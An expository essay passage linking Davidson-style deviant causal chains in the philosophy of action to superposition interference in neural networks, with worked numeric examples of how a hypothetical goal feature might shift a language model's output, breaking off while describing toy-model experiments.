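# Superposition interference as an unintended route from goal features to outputs

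## Features, superposition and deviant causes: the background

An artificial neural network represents many properties of its input as directions in a space of numbers. It usually represents more properties than the space has dimensions, so the directions overlap. Superposition interference occurs when a later part of the network measures one direction and also picks up a little of any other active directions that overlap with it. If one of those directions represents a goal, the interference can in principle push the output towards that goal without passing through the computation the network learned in training for pursuing it.

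Since the 1960s, philosophers of action have studied a similar-looking situation in people, which they call a deviant causal chain. A person wants a result and the wanting causes it, but only by accident, so the person did not bring it about on purpose.

### The causal theory of action

A person's arm can go up because they raise it, or because someone else lifts it while they sleep. The central question in the philosophy of action is what distinguishes an action from a mere movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry describes the causal theory as possibly the most widely accepted answer. The theory holds that a movement is an intentional action because of its causal connection to certain mental states.

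The modern form of the theory comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), a collection whose opening essay dates from 1963. Davidson argues that someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind, such as a desire, a sense of duty or a passing urge, and believes that their action is of that kind. He calls this pair of attitude and belief the primary reason. For example, someone who flips a switch may want to turn on the light and believe that flipping the switch will do it. The pair justifies the act in a thin sense, since the agent saw something to be said for it. Davidson also claims that the pair causes the act.

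The justification applies to the act under a particular description. Suppose that by turning on the light, the person at the switch also alerts a prowler to his presence, without knowing the prowler is there. According to Davidson, he has done one thing that can be described in several ways. His desire and belief give a reason for it as "turning on the light" but not as "alerting the prowler", so he turned on the light intentionally and alerted the prowler unintentionally.

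Causation matters here because a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. The *Action* entry illustrates this with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes that Gus will give him one. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either pair would justify the trip, but suppose he went for the haircut. On Davidson's account, this means that the wish for a haircut caused the trip and the wish for soda did not.

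His opponents, many of them influenced by the later Wittgenstein, held that reasons could not be causes. They argued that a reason is logically connected to the action it explains, whereas a cause and its effect must be logically independent. The usual reply is that the logical connection holds between descriptions, not between events. For example, describing a burn as sunburn implies that the sun caused it, but the sun and the burn are still separate things.

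Later causal theorists changed their view of which mental state causes action. A person can want clean teeth and know that dentists clean teeth without ever setting off for the dentist. Many therefore hold that an intention, which they treat as a state distinct from belief and desire, settles what the person will do and produces the movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry gives a rough formula that covers both versions: something is an intentional action if and only if the right mental states and events cause it "in the right way".

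### The climber and the pigs

Davidson himself found the problem with those last four words. In his 1973 essay "Freedom to Act", he describes a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This want and belief unnerve him so much that he loosens his hold. His attitudes would justify letting go, and they cause him to let go, yet he may never have chosen to do it, and he did not do it intentionally.

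The philosopher Brewer, retelling the case, says the fault is that the link between the reason and what it is a reason for is causally irrelevant. The climber's thought loosens his grip because it frightens him, and an equally frightening thought about something else could have loosened it just as well. It is a coincidence that the movement matches the wish, even though the wish caused the movement.

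The same essay contains a case that Davidson credits to Daniel Bennett. A man tries to kill someone by shooting at him and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. Here too, a mental state causes the result the man wanted by a path he did not foresee. But the deviation comes later than in the climber's case. The gunman intentionally aimed and pulled the trigger, and only then did events depart from his plan, whereas the climber did not even let go intentionally.

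Philosophers distinguish the cases using the notion of a basic action, roughly something a person can do without doing anything else in order to do it, such as raising a hand. Giving a signal by raising a hand is non-basic. In consequential deviance, which the pigs illustrate, the agent performs a basic action and the deviation occurs between the movement and its effects. In basic deviance, which the climber illustrates, the deviation occurs between the mental state and the movement. An intention causes the matching bodily movement, but in a way that leaves the movement outside the agent's control. (Davidson's climber has only a want and a belief; many later writers give him an intention, and the problem remains.) Other authors call these two kinds secondary and primary deviance, or consequential and antecedental waywardness.

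Consequential deviance looks like the easier of the two to rule out. One could require that the result come about roughly as the agent planned, and the gunman did not plan on the pigs. Davidson discusses a version by David Armstrong, who required the chain of events to follow the agent's practical reasoning, in which pulling the trigger fires the gun and the bullet hits its target. Davidson was unsure whether this would work even for the pigs, and he thought the difficulty insurmountable for the climber. People don't plan how an intention will move their fingers, so the chain has no plan to match. It doesn't help to add a mental step, in which the belief and the want first cause a want to loosen the hold, and this new want causes the loosening. Nervousness could still be how the new want arises or how it loosens the hold.

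The theory therefore has to explain "in the right way" without assuming what it set out to explain. It was meant to define intentional action using only mental states, movements and causation. If "the right way" means "the way in which intentions cause intentional actions" or "the way that leaves the agent in control", the definition relies on an unexplained notion of action or control. Davidson despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to rationalize it, and he gave up on an analysis he had anticipated in his 1963 essay, though he still believed that reasons are causes.

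Other causal theorists have kept looking for the missing condition, for example in the directness of the causal link, its sensitivity to exactly what the agent intends, or the proper function of the mechanism. One recurring idea is guidance, the continuing adjustment of behaviour towards a goal as circumstances and information change. Fright opens the climber's hand in the same way whether or not opening it still serves his purpose. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) takes such cases as a reason to stop trying to rescue causal theories and to start from control instead.

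Yashin (2025), in *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, extends the problem from muscle movements to devices that turn a user's brain activity directly into commands for a computer. He argues that whether a malfunction makes the result deviant depends on where one draws the boundary of the system that enables the action. The agent in his account is still a human with intentions. We can't assume that a neural network has intentions, but we can inspect its internal paths from one state to another in a way that we can't inspect the climber's.

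### Features, directions and readouts

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its activations. A list of two numbers gives a point on a sheet of paper, or an arrow from the centre of the sheet to that point. A list of several hundred numbers gives an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions, where the same geometry applies.

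A feature is a property of the input, or of the network's own state, that the network represents, usually as a direction in this space. It might be a curve in an image, or the fact that a passage is in French. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites the best-known example, which comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting the arrow for "man" from the arrow for "king" and adding the arrow for "woman" gives the arrow for "queen", which suggests that gender and royalty each have their own direction. When several features are active, the activations are the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Although this step from features to activations is simple, the features themselves may depend on the input in complicated ways.

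The definition of a feature is not firmly settled. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions and commit to none, though they write with one in mind: features are the properties to which a sufficiently large network would devote single neurons (a neuron being one entry in the list of activations). Researchers still dispute how far real networks depart from that arrangement. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that individual neurons in the MLP layers, a standard component of language models, give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. Researchers had adopted sparse autoencoders to extract features from neurons that seemed to mix them.

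The language models discussed here are transformers, in which a shared list of numbers called the residual stream runs from input to output. Each component takes its input from the stream and adds its result back to it. A component detects a feature with a readout, which is the inner product of the activations and the feature's direction. This is computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If the direction has length one, the readout is how far the activations extend along it.

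The final output works in the same way. To predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit, then converts the scores into probabilities. A matrix called the unembedding holds one direction for each token, and a token's logit is the readout of the final residual stream along that token's direction (many models rescale the stream first). Because the stream is a sum, the logit is too, so researchers can split it into contributions from the separate paths that lead to it.

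### Superposition and interference

If every feature had a direction at right angles to all the others, each readout would return exactly one feature. But a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* such directions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer whose residual stream has 256 dimensions. The logits for its 4,096 vocabulary tokens and the 4,096 features used to analyze its MLP layer all have to share those dimensions.

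In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, in overlapping directions from which each feature can still be recovered. For example, three features can be stored in two dimensions as arrows of length one from the centre of a clock face, pointing to twelve, four and eight. Three arrows in a plane can't all be at right angles to one another. These are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an inner product of −0.5. If only the twelve o'clock feature is active, at strength 1, the readouts are 1 for that feature and −0.5 for each of the others. If the network then sets negative values to zero, as the common ReLU function does, it recovers all three features correctly from two numbers.

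The arrangement has a price, which falls due when features are active together. With twelve and four both at strength 1, each reads as 0.5, because each takes half a unit from the other. Interference is this part of a readout: the part that comes from other active features whose directions overlap with the one being read. For directions *d* of length one and feature strengths *x*, the readout of feature *j* is

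*x*ⱼ + Σ *x*ᵢ (*d*ᵢ · *d*ⱼ), summed over every other feature *i*,

and everything after the plus sign is interference.

Interference can also be positive. If the four o'clock arrow is moved to two o'clock, 60 degrees from twelve, its inner product with the twelve o'clock arrow becomes +0.5. A fully active twelve o'clock feature now makes the two o'clock feature read as half present when it is absent, and setting negative values to zero doesn't remove this error. The network could subtract a fixed amount from every readout, but it would then miss real signals that are weak.

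Whether the benefit of superposition outweighs the interference depends on how often features occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network represented more than two, with some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Overlaps can be far smaller in high-dimensional spaces than in two dimensions, because a great many directions fit if each pair can be slightly off perpendicular.

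### Two routes from a goal to an output

Researchers measure how strongly one feature acts on another, or on a logit, by multiplying together the matrices between them. The result is an effective connection called a virtual weight. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note labelled very preliminary, points out that when features share dimensions, the virtual weights between them must overlap too. Some of these weights carry out the computation the model learned in training. Others, called interference weights, result only from the sharing and are irrelevant or harmful to the model's performance, but activity still passes along them.

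To complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the one-layer transformer has to follow the token "IN" with "E". But its strongest direct connection from "IN" to any logit favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. That connection doesn't help the model predict the training data, and there would be no reason for it to be large if training had set each virtual weight separately.

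The example of "IN" and "utions" involves no goal, but the comparison with the climber has to start from a goal feature, a feature whose activity represents an outcome the system is working towards. This leaves open whether such a feature amounts to a desire or an intention. Suppose that a model is drafting a letter of complaint and that a goal feature represents the customer getting a refund. Later layers read this feature together with others that represent what the letter has already covered and whether the sentence has reached the point of making a request. Where the word fits, they raise the logit of "refund". This is the trained route, the path from a goal feature to an output through the computation that training kept because it lowers the loss, a measure of how bad the model's predictions are.

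Suppose also that the direction of the goal feature happens to point partly in the direction of the token "refund". Then the goal feature adds to that token's logit wherever it is active, including in the middle of the address as well as in the request. This is an interference route, a path from a goal feature to an output that exists only because their directions overlap. If the addition is enough to change the output to "refund", the model produces a word that matches its goal. The goal feature has caused that word, but not through the computation that training shaped to use the goal. The example is hypothetical, and no known study isolates a case of this kind in a language model.

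The proposed parallel sets the parts of this story beside the climber's:

| Role | Human agent | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chain starts | Intention | Goal feature |
| What it produces | Bodily movement | Output |
| The deviant path | Nerves | Interference |
| The normal path | Guidance | Trained route |

Interference resembles basic deviance because it acts between the goal feature and the output. A counterpart to the pigs example would be a letter that the model wrote by the trained route and that won the refund through a clerk's mistake. The bottom row of the table is the least secure, because guidance means adjusting as circumstances change, and training can also produce a fixed response that does not adjust.

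An interference route is "unintended" in the sense that training did not select it. Training produced the overlap between features because packing in more features lowered the loss overall, even though the stray connections that came with the overlap raised it. "Unintended" does not refer to the wishes of the model or of the developers, who choose almost none of a network's individual connections.

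The boundary between interference and useful connections is not always sharp. Olah and colleagues consider two ways of drawing it. One is to compare a network's virtual weights with the ideal weights it would have if its features did not need to share dimensions, and count the difference as interference. A single connection can then be partly useful and partly noise. The other is to remove a connection and check whether the loss goes up. If it does, the connection is not interference, so an accidental overlap that regularly helped the predictions would not count.

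The parallel holds only if goal features in real models sometimes change the outputs that match them through overlap alone, which is an empirical question about networks. It also depends on the judgement that a path is outside the system's control if training did not select it, in roughly the sense that the climber's nerves were outside his.

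## How overlap between directions lets a goal feature move an output

### Splitting a readout into signal and interference

In the clock-face example, the network reads each feature along that feature's own direction, but a component can also read along some other direction *u*. Suppose that a layer has *m* dimensions and that its activations are *h* = Σ *a*ᵢ *w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, with length one, and *a*ᵢ is its activation. The readout of feature *j* is then

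*u* · *h* = *a*ⱼ (*u* · *w*ⱼ) + Σ *a*ᵢ (*u* · *w*ᵢ), where the sum runs over every feature except *j*.

The term for feature *j* is the signal and the rest is interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for anything in the activations that the features do not account for. If feature 1 is the goal feature, its contribution to the interference is *a*₁ (*u* · *w*₁), its activation multiplied by the overlap between its direction and the readout.

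*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes a feature's representation vector (*w*) from its probe vector (*u*). In its example, the representation vectors of a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature overlap, but two probes can still recover both features perfectly, provided the cat probe is at right angles to the happy vector and the happy probe is at right angles to the cat vector. A goal feature therefore disturbs a component only if it overlaps with the direction along which the component reads. Overlap with the representation vector of the feature the component detects isn't enough. Positive overlap with the reading direction inflates the reading, and negative overlap deflates it.

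The same formula applies to a logit, with the token's unembedding direction as *u*, but signal is harder to distinguish from interference here. A goal feature may overlap with the direction for "refund" because training aligned the two to predict the word, or because the layer had too few dimensions to keep them apart. In both cases, the product *a*₁ (*u* · *w*₁) gives the feature's contribution to the logit, but not the reason for the overlap.

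### How large the overlaps are

Suppose the directions are random. If we rotate the coordinates so that *w* lies along the first axis, the overlap *u* · *w* is the first coordinate of *u*. The squares of the *m* coordinates of *u* add to one, and no coordinate is special in a random direction, so each square averages 1/*m*. The overlap is as likely to be negative as positive, and its typical size is 1/√*m*, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and about 0.016 in 4,096.

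When *k* other features are active, each at strength 1, their contributions have random signs and partly cancel. The square of each contribution averages 1/*m*, and these averages add up to *k*/*m*, so the typical interference is √(*k*/*m*). With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.16, against a signal of 1. If all 100 overlaps were of typical size and had the same sign, the interference would be about 1.6, exceeding the signal.

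A careful arrangement of the directions can reduce overlap only so far. According to a result called the Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues review, any set of *N* directions of length one in *m* dimensions contains at least one pair whose overlap, ignoring its sign, is at least

√((*N* − *m*) / (*m*(*N* − 1))).

For three directions in two dimensions, the bound is 0.5, exactly the overlap of the arrows on the clock face. A more realistic case is Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta with 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*). For 128,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is about 0.0154, which is also the lowest possible root-mean-square overlap across all pairs. Random directions come very close, at about 0.0156.

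The bound does not determine which pairs overlap. A network could in principle give a goal feature its own dimension and represent the other features in the remaining dimensions. Individual overlaps can also be larger than the typical 0.016. Among 128,000 random token directions, the one best aligned with a random goal direction would overlap with it by about 0.07.

The width a layer needs depends on whether its readouts must work for every combination of active features or only for typical ones. Suppose 100 features are active and each readout may be wrong by at most 0.1. Keeping the typical interference √(*k*/*m*) below 0.1 takes about 10,000 dimensions. If every overlap has the same sign, the interference is *k*/√*m*, and keeping that below 0.1 takes about a million. This rough calculation assumes particular directions and readouts, but Garg and colleagues prove that for any choice of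 directions and linear readouts, the width that guarantees accuracy must grow almost as fast as the square of the number of features active at once. It only has to grow with the logarithm of the total number of features, so adding features takes little extra width as long as few are active together.

### What keeps interference small

Sparsity is the main protection against interference, since an absent feature contributes nothing. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a network stores two features in a single dimension by pointing them in opposite directions. Each feature is on with probability *p*, independently of the other, and otherwise off. One readout takes the positive part of the stored value and the other takes the negative part. They fail only when both features are on, because the two then cancel to zero. If *p* is 0.05, this happens on one input in 400. A network that kept one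 feature and dropped the other would be wrong about the dropped feature on one input in 20.

This result depends on the ReLU. Without it, the best linear readout accounts for only half of the variation in each feature, no matter how rarely the features are active.

Positive interference gets past a ReLU, but a network can remove much of it with a negative bias, which subtracts a fixed amount before the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks learned slight negative biases and lengthened the feature directions to make up for the lost signal. If the typical interference is 0.16, as above, and follows a bell curve, a bias of −0.5 lets it through about once in 1,500 readouts. A real signal of 1 comes out as 0.5, which later weights can double back to 1.

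Garg and colleagues prove that a bias and an activation function such as ReLU do not significantly increase the number of features a layer can store. This is compatible with the small networks, where the ReLU makes a great difference, because the theorem requires correct readouts for every permitted combination of active features, whereas a network in training lowers its average error over the combinations that occur. No readout can tell certain combinations apart. If all three features on the clock face are active at the same strength, their arrows add up to zero, and the layer's activations are the same as when no feature is active.

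Cancellation also limits interference. Some interference terms cancel by chance because their signs are random, and training can produce more cancellation. Shi and colleagues describe a small network, trained by Elhage and colleagues to output absolute values, in which one neuron wrongly excites an unrelated output while another inhibits it.

These protections may work less well against a goal feature than against most others. A feature for a particular place name is active for a few words, but a goal feature might stay active for as long as the system works towards the outcome, which could be the whole letter in the hypothetical complaint. During that time, the feature adds a roughly constant amount to every readout it overlaps with. Training can compensate for this if the goal is common in the training data, but it has few chances to do so if the goal, or its combination with a particular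 setting, is rare. Stevinson and colleagues point out that an adversary can construct inputs that activate features in combinations natural data never contains. An unusual task could also activate such combinations, even without an adversary.

### Why logits are more exposed

A language model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. This step has no ReLU, so no threshold removes a small change to a logit. If token A's logit exceeds token B's by *z*, the odds of A against B are *e* to the power *z*. Adding δ to A's logit multiplies those odds by *e* to the power δ, however small δ is.

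The effect on the output still depends on how close the two tokens' logits were before the push. For small δ, the probability of A changes by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ, where *p* is its probability before the push. A push of 0.5 raises A's probability from 0.50 to 0.62, but only from 0.010 to 0.016. If the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, the same push changes the output to A only if A was behind by less than 0.5.

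*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses a measure of effectiveness that captures this dependence. It is half the variance of the amounts a connection adds to the logits, weighted by the model's output probabilities and averaged over the training data. For a connection that adds δ to a single token with probability *p*, each occasion contributes ½δ²*p*(1 − *p*), which is close to zero if the token is very unlikely. The measure is exactly zero for a connection that adds the same amount to every logit, since that leaves the probabilities unchanged. The large connection from "IN" to "utions" had little effect on the output because other paths had already made "utions" improbable.

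Only differences between logits matter, and the difference between the logits of A and B is itself a readout along *u*ₐ − *u*ᵦ, the difference between the two tokens' directions. A goal feature can therefore help A by overlapping with A's direction or by pointing away from B's. For random directions, the typical overlap with this difference is √(2/*m*), somewhat larger than the overlap with either token alone. Stevinson and colleagues derive a related result for a simple linear classifier. The small change to the input that most favours one class over another alters each input feature in proportion to its overlap with the difference between the two class directions, even if the feature has nothing to do with either class.

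### A worked example with two outputs

In this invented example, a model is choosing between two tokens. A matches the model's goal and B does not. A's logit starts 0.3 behind B's. Let *g* be 1 if the goal is active and 0 if it is not, and let *e* be 1 if the evidence says that A would serve the goal at this point and 0 otherwise. The trained route adds

4 × max(0, *g* + *e* − 1.5)

to A's logit. If only one of the two is present, *g* + *e* is 1 and the route adds nothing. If both are present, it adds 2. In the letter of complaint, A could be "refund", and the evidence would be that the sentence has reached the request.

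When the goal is active, its feature has an activation of 5. Suppose its direction has an overlap of 0.1 with A's direction and none with B's. The interference route then adds 0.5 to A's logit whenever the goal is active, regardless of the evidence. The table gives the probability that the model outputs A for this overlap and two others, assuming A and B are the only candidates.

| Goal active? | Evidence for A? | Overlap +0.1 | Overlap 0 | Overlap −0.1 |
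|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| No | Yes | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Yes | No | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The most important row is the one with the goal and no evidence. The trained route adds nothing there, but with an overlap of +0.1 the goal feature moves A's logit from 0.3 below B's to 0.2 above it. If the model always outputs the token with the higher logit, switching the goal on changes its output from B to A solely through the interference route. Even if the evidence showed that A would ruin the chances of achieving the goal, *e* would still be 0 and the goal feature would still add 0.5.

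If the model samples from the probabilities, it is harder to say what caused any single output. The model would produce A 43% of the time without the goal, and the goal raises this to 55%, so interference accounts for only a fifth to a quarter of the A outputs in this row. When the evidence is also present, the trained route would usually produce A by itself, and interference only raises the probability from 85% to 90%.

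An overlap of 0.1 is typical of random directions in 100 dimensions but would be extremely rare for a random pair in 4,096. At the typical overlap for that width, an activation of 5 adds only about 0.08, which leaves A still behind B, with a probability of 0.44. Even the token best aligned with the goal direction, with an overlap of 0.07, would gain only 0.35, just enough to close a gap of 0.3. These numbers assume token directions of length one, and longer directions would increase the push in proportion. In a wide model, an interference route from a single goal feature therefore needs an unusually large overlap, a very strong activation, a long token direction or a very small gap between the tokens. Other active features would also interfere, and a hundred of them at strength 1 would add typical noise of 0.16, twice the goal feature's 0.08.

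### Why a match with the goal is accidental

If the directions are random, an overlap of −0.1 is as likely as one of +0.1. With the negative overlap, the goal feature pushes the output away from the goal's own target, and A falls to 0.31 when the evidence is missing. Across a large vocabulary, a goal feature with a random direction raises about half the logits and lowers the rest, and the token that matches the goal is no more likely to gain than any other.

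Interference from goal features therefore also changes outputs in ways that don't match the goal. Most of these outputs would be like "utions" after "IN", unrelated to the goal. A researcher who collected only the matching cases could easily mistake coincidences for a mechanism that serves the goal.

One way to check whether a connection is accidental is to retrain the model from a different random seed. Olah and colleagues trained pairs of small networks that differed only in their seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of data. In pairs that had not finished training, the useful connections were positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were independent of those in the other. With longer training, the interference weights became more structured but still did not fully agree between the two networks. If a goal feature promoted its target purely through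 overlap, the same connection in a model trained from another seed would be about as likely to suppress the target as to promote it.

But the assumption of random directions is a simplification. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why features share dimensions. In incidental interference, a network packs together unrelated features that rarely occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. In structural interference, features share dimensions because they are related, as the days of the week may do to represent their cyclic order. A goal feature for a refund and the token "refund" are related, so their overlap might well be positive more often than chance predicts. But related features can also point away from each other. In an illustration by Ivanov and colleagues, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a shared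 plane, and each has a negative overlap with the other two.

There is also reason to doubt that the overlap between a goal and its own target is random, because the two will often occur together in the training data, giving training many chances to adjust the connection between them. If a direct push towards "refund" improved predictions on average, training would keep or strengthen it. Under the loss-based definition, that push would not be interference, even if it sometimes put the word in the wrong place. Overlap between correlated features can also help to recover them, which is called constructive interference. An accidental match is more likely to survive where the goal and the target rarely occurred together in training, because the loss there hardly depends on the connection.

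### When interference triggers a later feature

Besides acting on a logit directly, the goal feature can overlap with a readout in an earlier layer and switch on another feature, which then affects the output through the network's ordinary computation.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) gives a simple model of how this can happen. A neuron can detect that two on-or-off features are both present by adding them, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. The result is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. In the paper's construction, each neuron also receives other features, because the network needs far fewer neurons if many pairs share them. The input to the ReLU is then −1, plus the two features, plus interference from any other connected features that are active. One feature of the pair and one unrelated connected feature are enough to make the neuron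 fire. The construction keeps the resulting error small by averaging over many neurons, each of which receives a different random set of features.

In the worked example, suppose the goal feature overlaps with neither token but does overlap with the direction along which the network reads the evidence. If the overlap is 0.1, an activation of 5 makes the evidence read as 0.5 when there is none. The trained route then adds 4 × max(0, 1 + 0.5 − 1.5), which is still zero. But if the overlap is 0.2, the evidence reads as 1, or fully present, so the trained route adds 2 and the probability of A rises from 0.43 to 0.85. Because of the threshold, interference in an earlier layer may have no effect or a much larger effect than the same overlap would have on a logit. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that connections from tokens to internal features show the same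 mixture of helpful and harmful weights as connections to logits, though they generally affect the output less.

This path is an interference route because it exists only because two directions overlap, but its later steps are the ones that developed in training for using evidence. The nearest human counterpart would be wishful thinking, in which a wish produces a false belief and the person then acts on it in a controlled way. The climber's nerves, by contrast, loosen his hold without producing a belief that he then acts on.

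Errors of this kind can also build up from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues therefore require every reading of a feature to be within a small error ε of its true value, 0 or 1. This is stricter than requiring that a readout can separate the feature's presence from its absence. If a readout can only just tell whether each of two features is present, it may be impossible for the next layer to compute whether both are. For deep networks, Hänni and colleagues outline a construction in which each layer of computation is followed by a correction layer that cleans up values near 0 or 1 by rounding them. Such a layer would erase a small push from a goal feature, but a large push would make it round to the wrong value. Their theorem shows that networks with these correction layers can exist, but leaves open whether training produces them.

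### Storing features takes less width than computing with them

The trained route in the example has to compute a combination of the goal and the evidence. The interference route only requires the network to store the goal feature in a direction that overlaps with another feature's direction. The difference matters because a layer can store many more features than it can compute.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, compare the number of neurons needed to store features with the number needed to compute new ones. If few features are active at once, a layer can store *N* of them in a number of neurons that grows only with log *N*. Adler and Shavit prove that a network needs at least about √(*N* log *N*) neurons to compute *N* new features that each indicate whether a particular pair of inputs is present.

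The proof counts the ways to assign the *N* pairs to the *N* outputs. There are *N* × (*N* − 1) × … × 1 of them, and the network's weights must specify which one it computes, which takes about *N* log *N* bits. A layer with *n* neurons reading from *n* others has *n*² weights. If the number of bits per weight and the number of layers are both fixed, *n*² must be at least about *N* log *N*, so *n* must be at least about √(*N* log *N*). For a million features, ignoring constant factors, that is about 4,500 neurons, while log *N* is about 20. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that computes the assignment with about √*N* × log *N* neurons, or 20,000 by the same rough estimate, so the lower bound is not far from what is achievable.

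Shi and colleagues stress that the bound applies to an architecture whose weights can be set to compute any assignment in the family. A single task may need fewer neurons. For the fixed task of computing every pair of *M* inputs, for instance, Hänni and colleagues need only about √*M* neurons to produce roughly *M*²/2 outputs, apart from logarithmic factors and the allowed error. These results describe how width grows for very large networks, and the constants and logarithms they leave out can be enormous at realistic sizes.

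A similar count explains why training cannot set all of a network's unwanted connections to zero. If 128,000 features in a 4,096-dimensional layer act on 128,000 logits, there are about 16 billion virtual weights connecting them. These weights all come from two matrices, one of feature directions and one of token directions, which together contain only about a billion numbers. With roughly sixteen connections for every adjustable number, training cannot set each connection separately. It can shape the connections that most affect the loss, but the resulting directions also determine the others.

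A layer may even represent a combination of a goal and evidence by accident. Hänni and colleagues prove that in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, linear readouts can accurately detect whether any two input features are both active, as long as few features are active at once. Being able to read "goal and evidence" from a model's activations therefore does not show that training built a route that uses the combination. To show that, a researcher would have to change the combination inside the model and see the output change.

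## Experiments on small networks: when training suppresses, tolerates or uses interference

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained language model, so it is hard to say how much of the connection between any two features is interference. Researchers avoid this problem by training small networks on data that they generate or select themselves. They then know every feature, how often it occurs and what a perfect network would output.

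### The 2022 toy model

Most of these experiments follow a design by Elhage and colleagues. The network receives a list *x* of feature values, compresses it into a shorter list *h* = *Wx*, and tries to recover the original:

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Each column of the matrix *W* is the direction of one feature, and *b* is a list of biases. The entries of *W*ᵀ*W* are the inner products between directions. The diagonal entries give how strongly each feature contributes to its own reading, and the off-diagonal entries are the overlaps. Each feature is zero with probability *S*, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, with more weight on the more important features.

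Elhage and colleagues also trained a network with 20 features and five dimensions, where each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. As with five features in two dimensions, the network stored more features as they became rarer. A version without the ReLU never stored more than the five most important features. In the ReLU network, the less important features were the first to share dimensions. They began in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions and moved to more crowded arrangements as sparsity increased.

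Opposite pairs appear first because their interference is negative on the inputs that dominate the loss. When features are rare, most inputs that contain any feature contain only one, and on these inputs the ReLU removes negative interference, so it doesn't raise the loss. Positive interference does raise the loss unless a negative bias removes it.

With five equally important features in two dimensions, each active on 5% of inputs, the directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have an inner product of 0.31. Non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart and have an inner product of −0.81. The table gives the five readings after the ReLU, for directions of length one and no bias.

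| Active features (strength 1) | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, feature 2 is absent but has the highest reading, because features 1 and 3 nearly cancel each other while both add to the reading of feature 2, whose direction lies between theirs. A negative bias makes this worse. If the bias removes the false 0.31 readings in the first row, and the directions lengthen so that feature 1 still reads as 1, then features 1 and 3 together give readings of 0 for themselves and 0.45 for feature 2.

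Training tolerates the error because it is rare. When each feature is active 5% of the time, about 20% of inputs contain exactly one active feature and about 2% contain more than one. None of these features represents a goal, but if feature 1 were a goal and feature 2 an output that matched it, the same arithmetic would make the goal produce the output whenever feature 3 was also active.

Elhage and colleagues also varied which features occurred together, and found that the overlaps between features depended on these correlations in the data. With enough room, the networks placed correlated features at right angles. With less room, they placed these features close together, which made the interference between them positive, and with even less they merged them into a single direction. Features that never occurred together tended to point away from each other.

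A network may also give a feature no direction. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same model with equally important features and reports a phase in which directions have to overlap and the network still sacrifices some features. A sacrificed feature cannot affect the output through interference or through a trained computation.

### Reading overlaps as connections

Olah and colleagues use the same network to study connections between features, treating *W*ᵀ*W* as the virtual weights of a simple circuit that copies each feature to itself. A perfect copying circuit has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so any connection between two different features must come from their sharing dimensions.

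Olah and colleagues' first network stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, and each feature is active on 2% of inputs. It has 10,000 virtual weights, but the copying task requires only the 100 on the diagonal. They stopped training early because the results then looked more like those from a previous study of a one-layer language model. They trained this network from two random seeds, and with longer training the useful weights came to agree perfectly between the two, while the interference weights still did not.

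Discarding small weights may fail to remove interference, because some interference weights may be large. To show this, Olah and colleagues built a network with a harder task, which is to approximate *y* = ReLU(*Ax* + *v*) rather than copy its input. *A* is a random matrix of intended connections, and every entry of *v* is −0.1. The network compresses the features with one matrix and reads them out with another.

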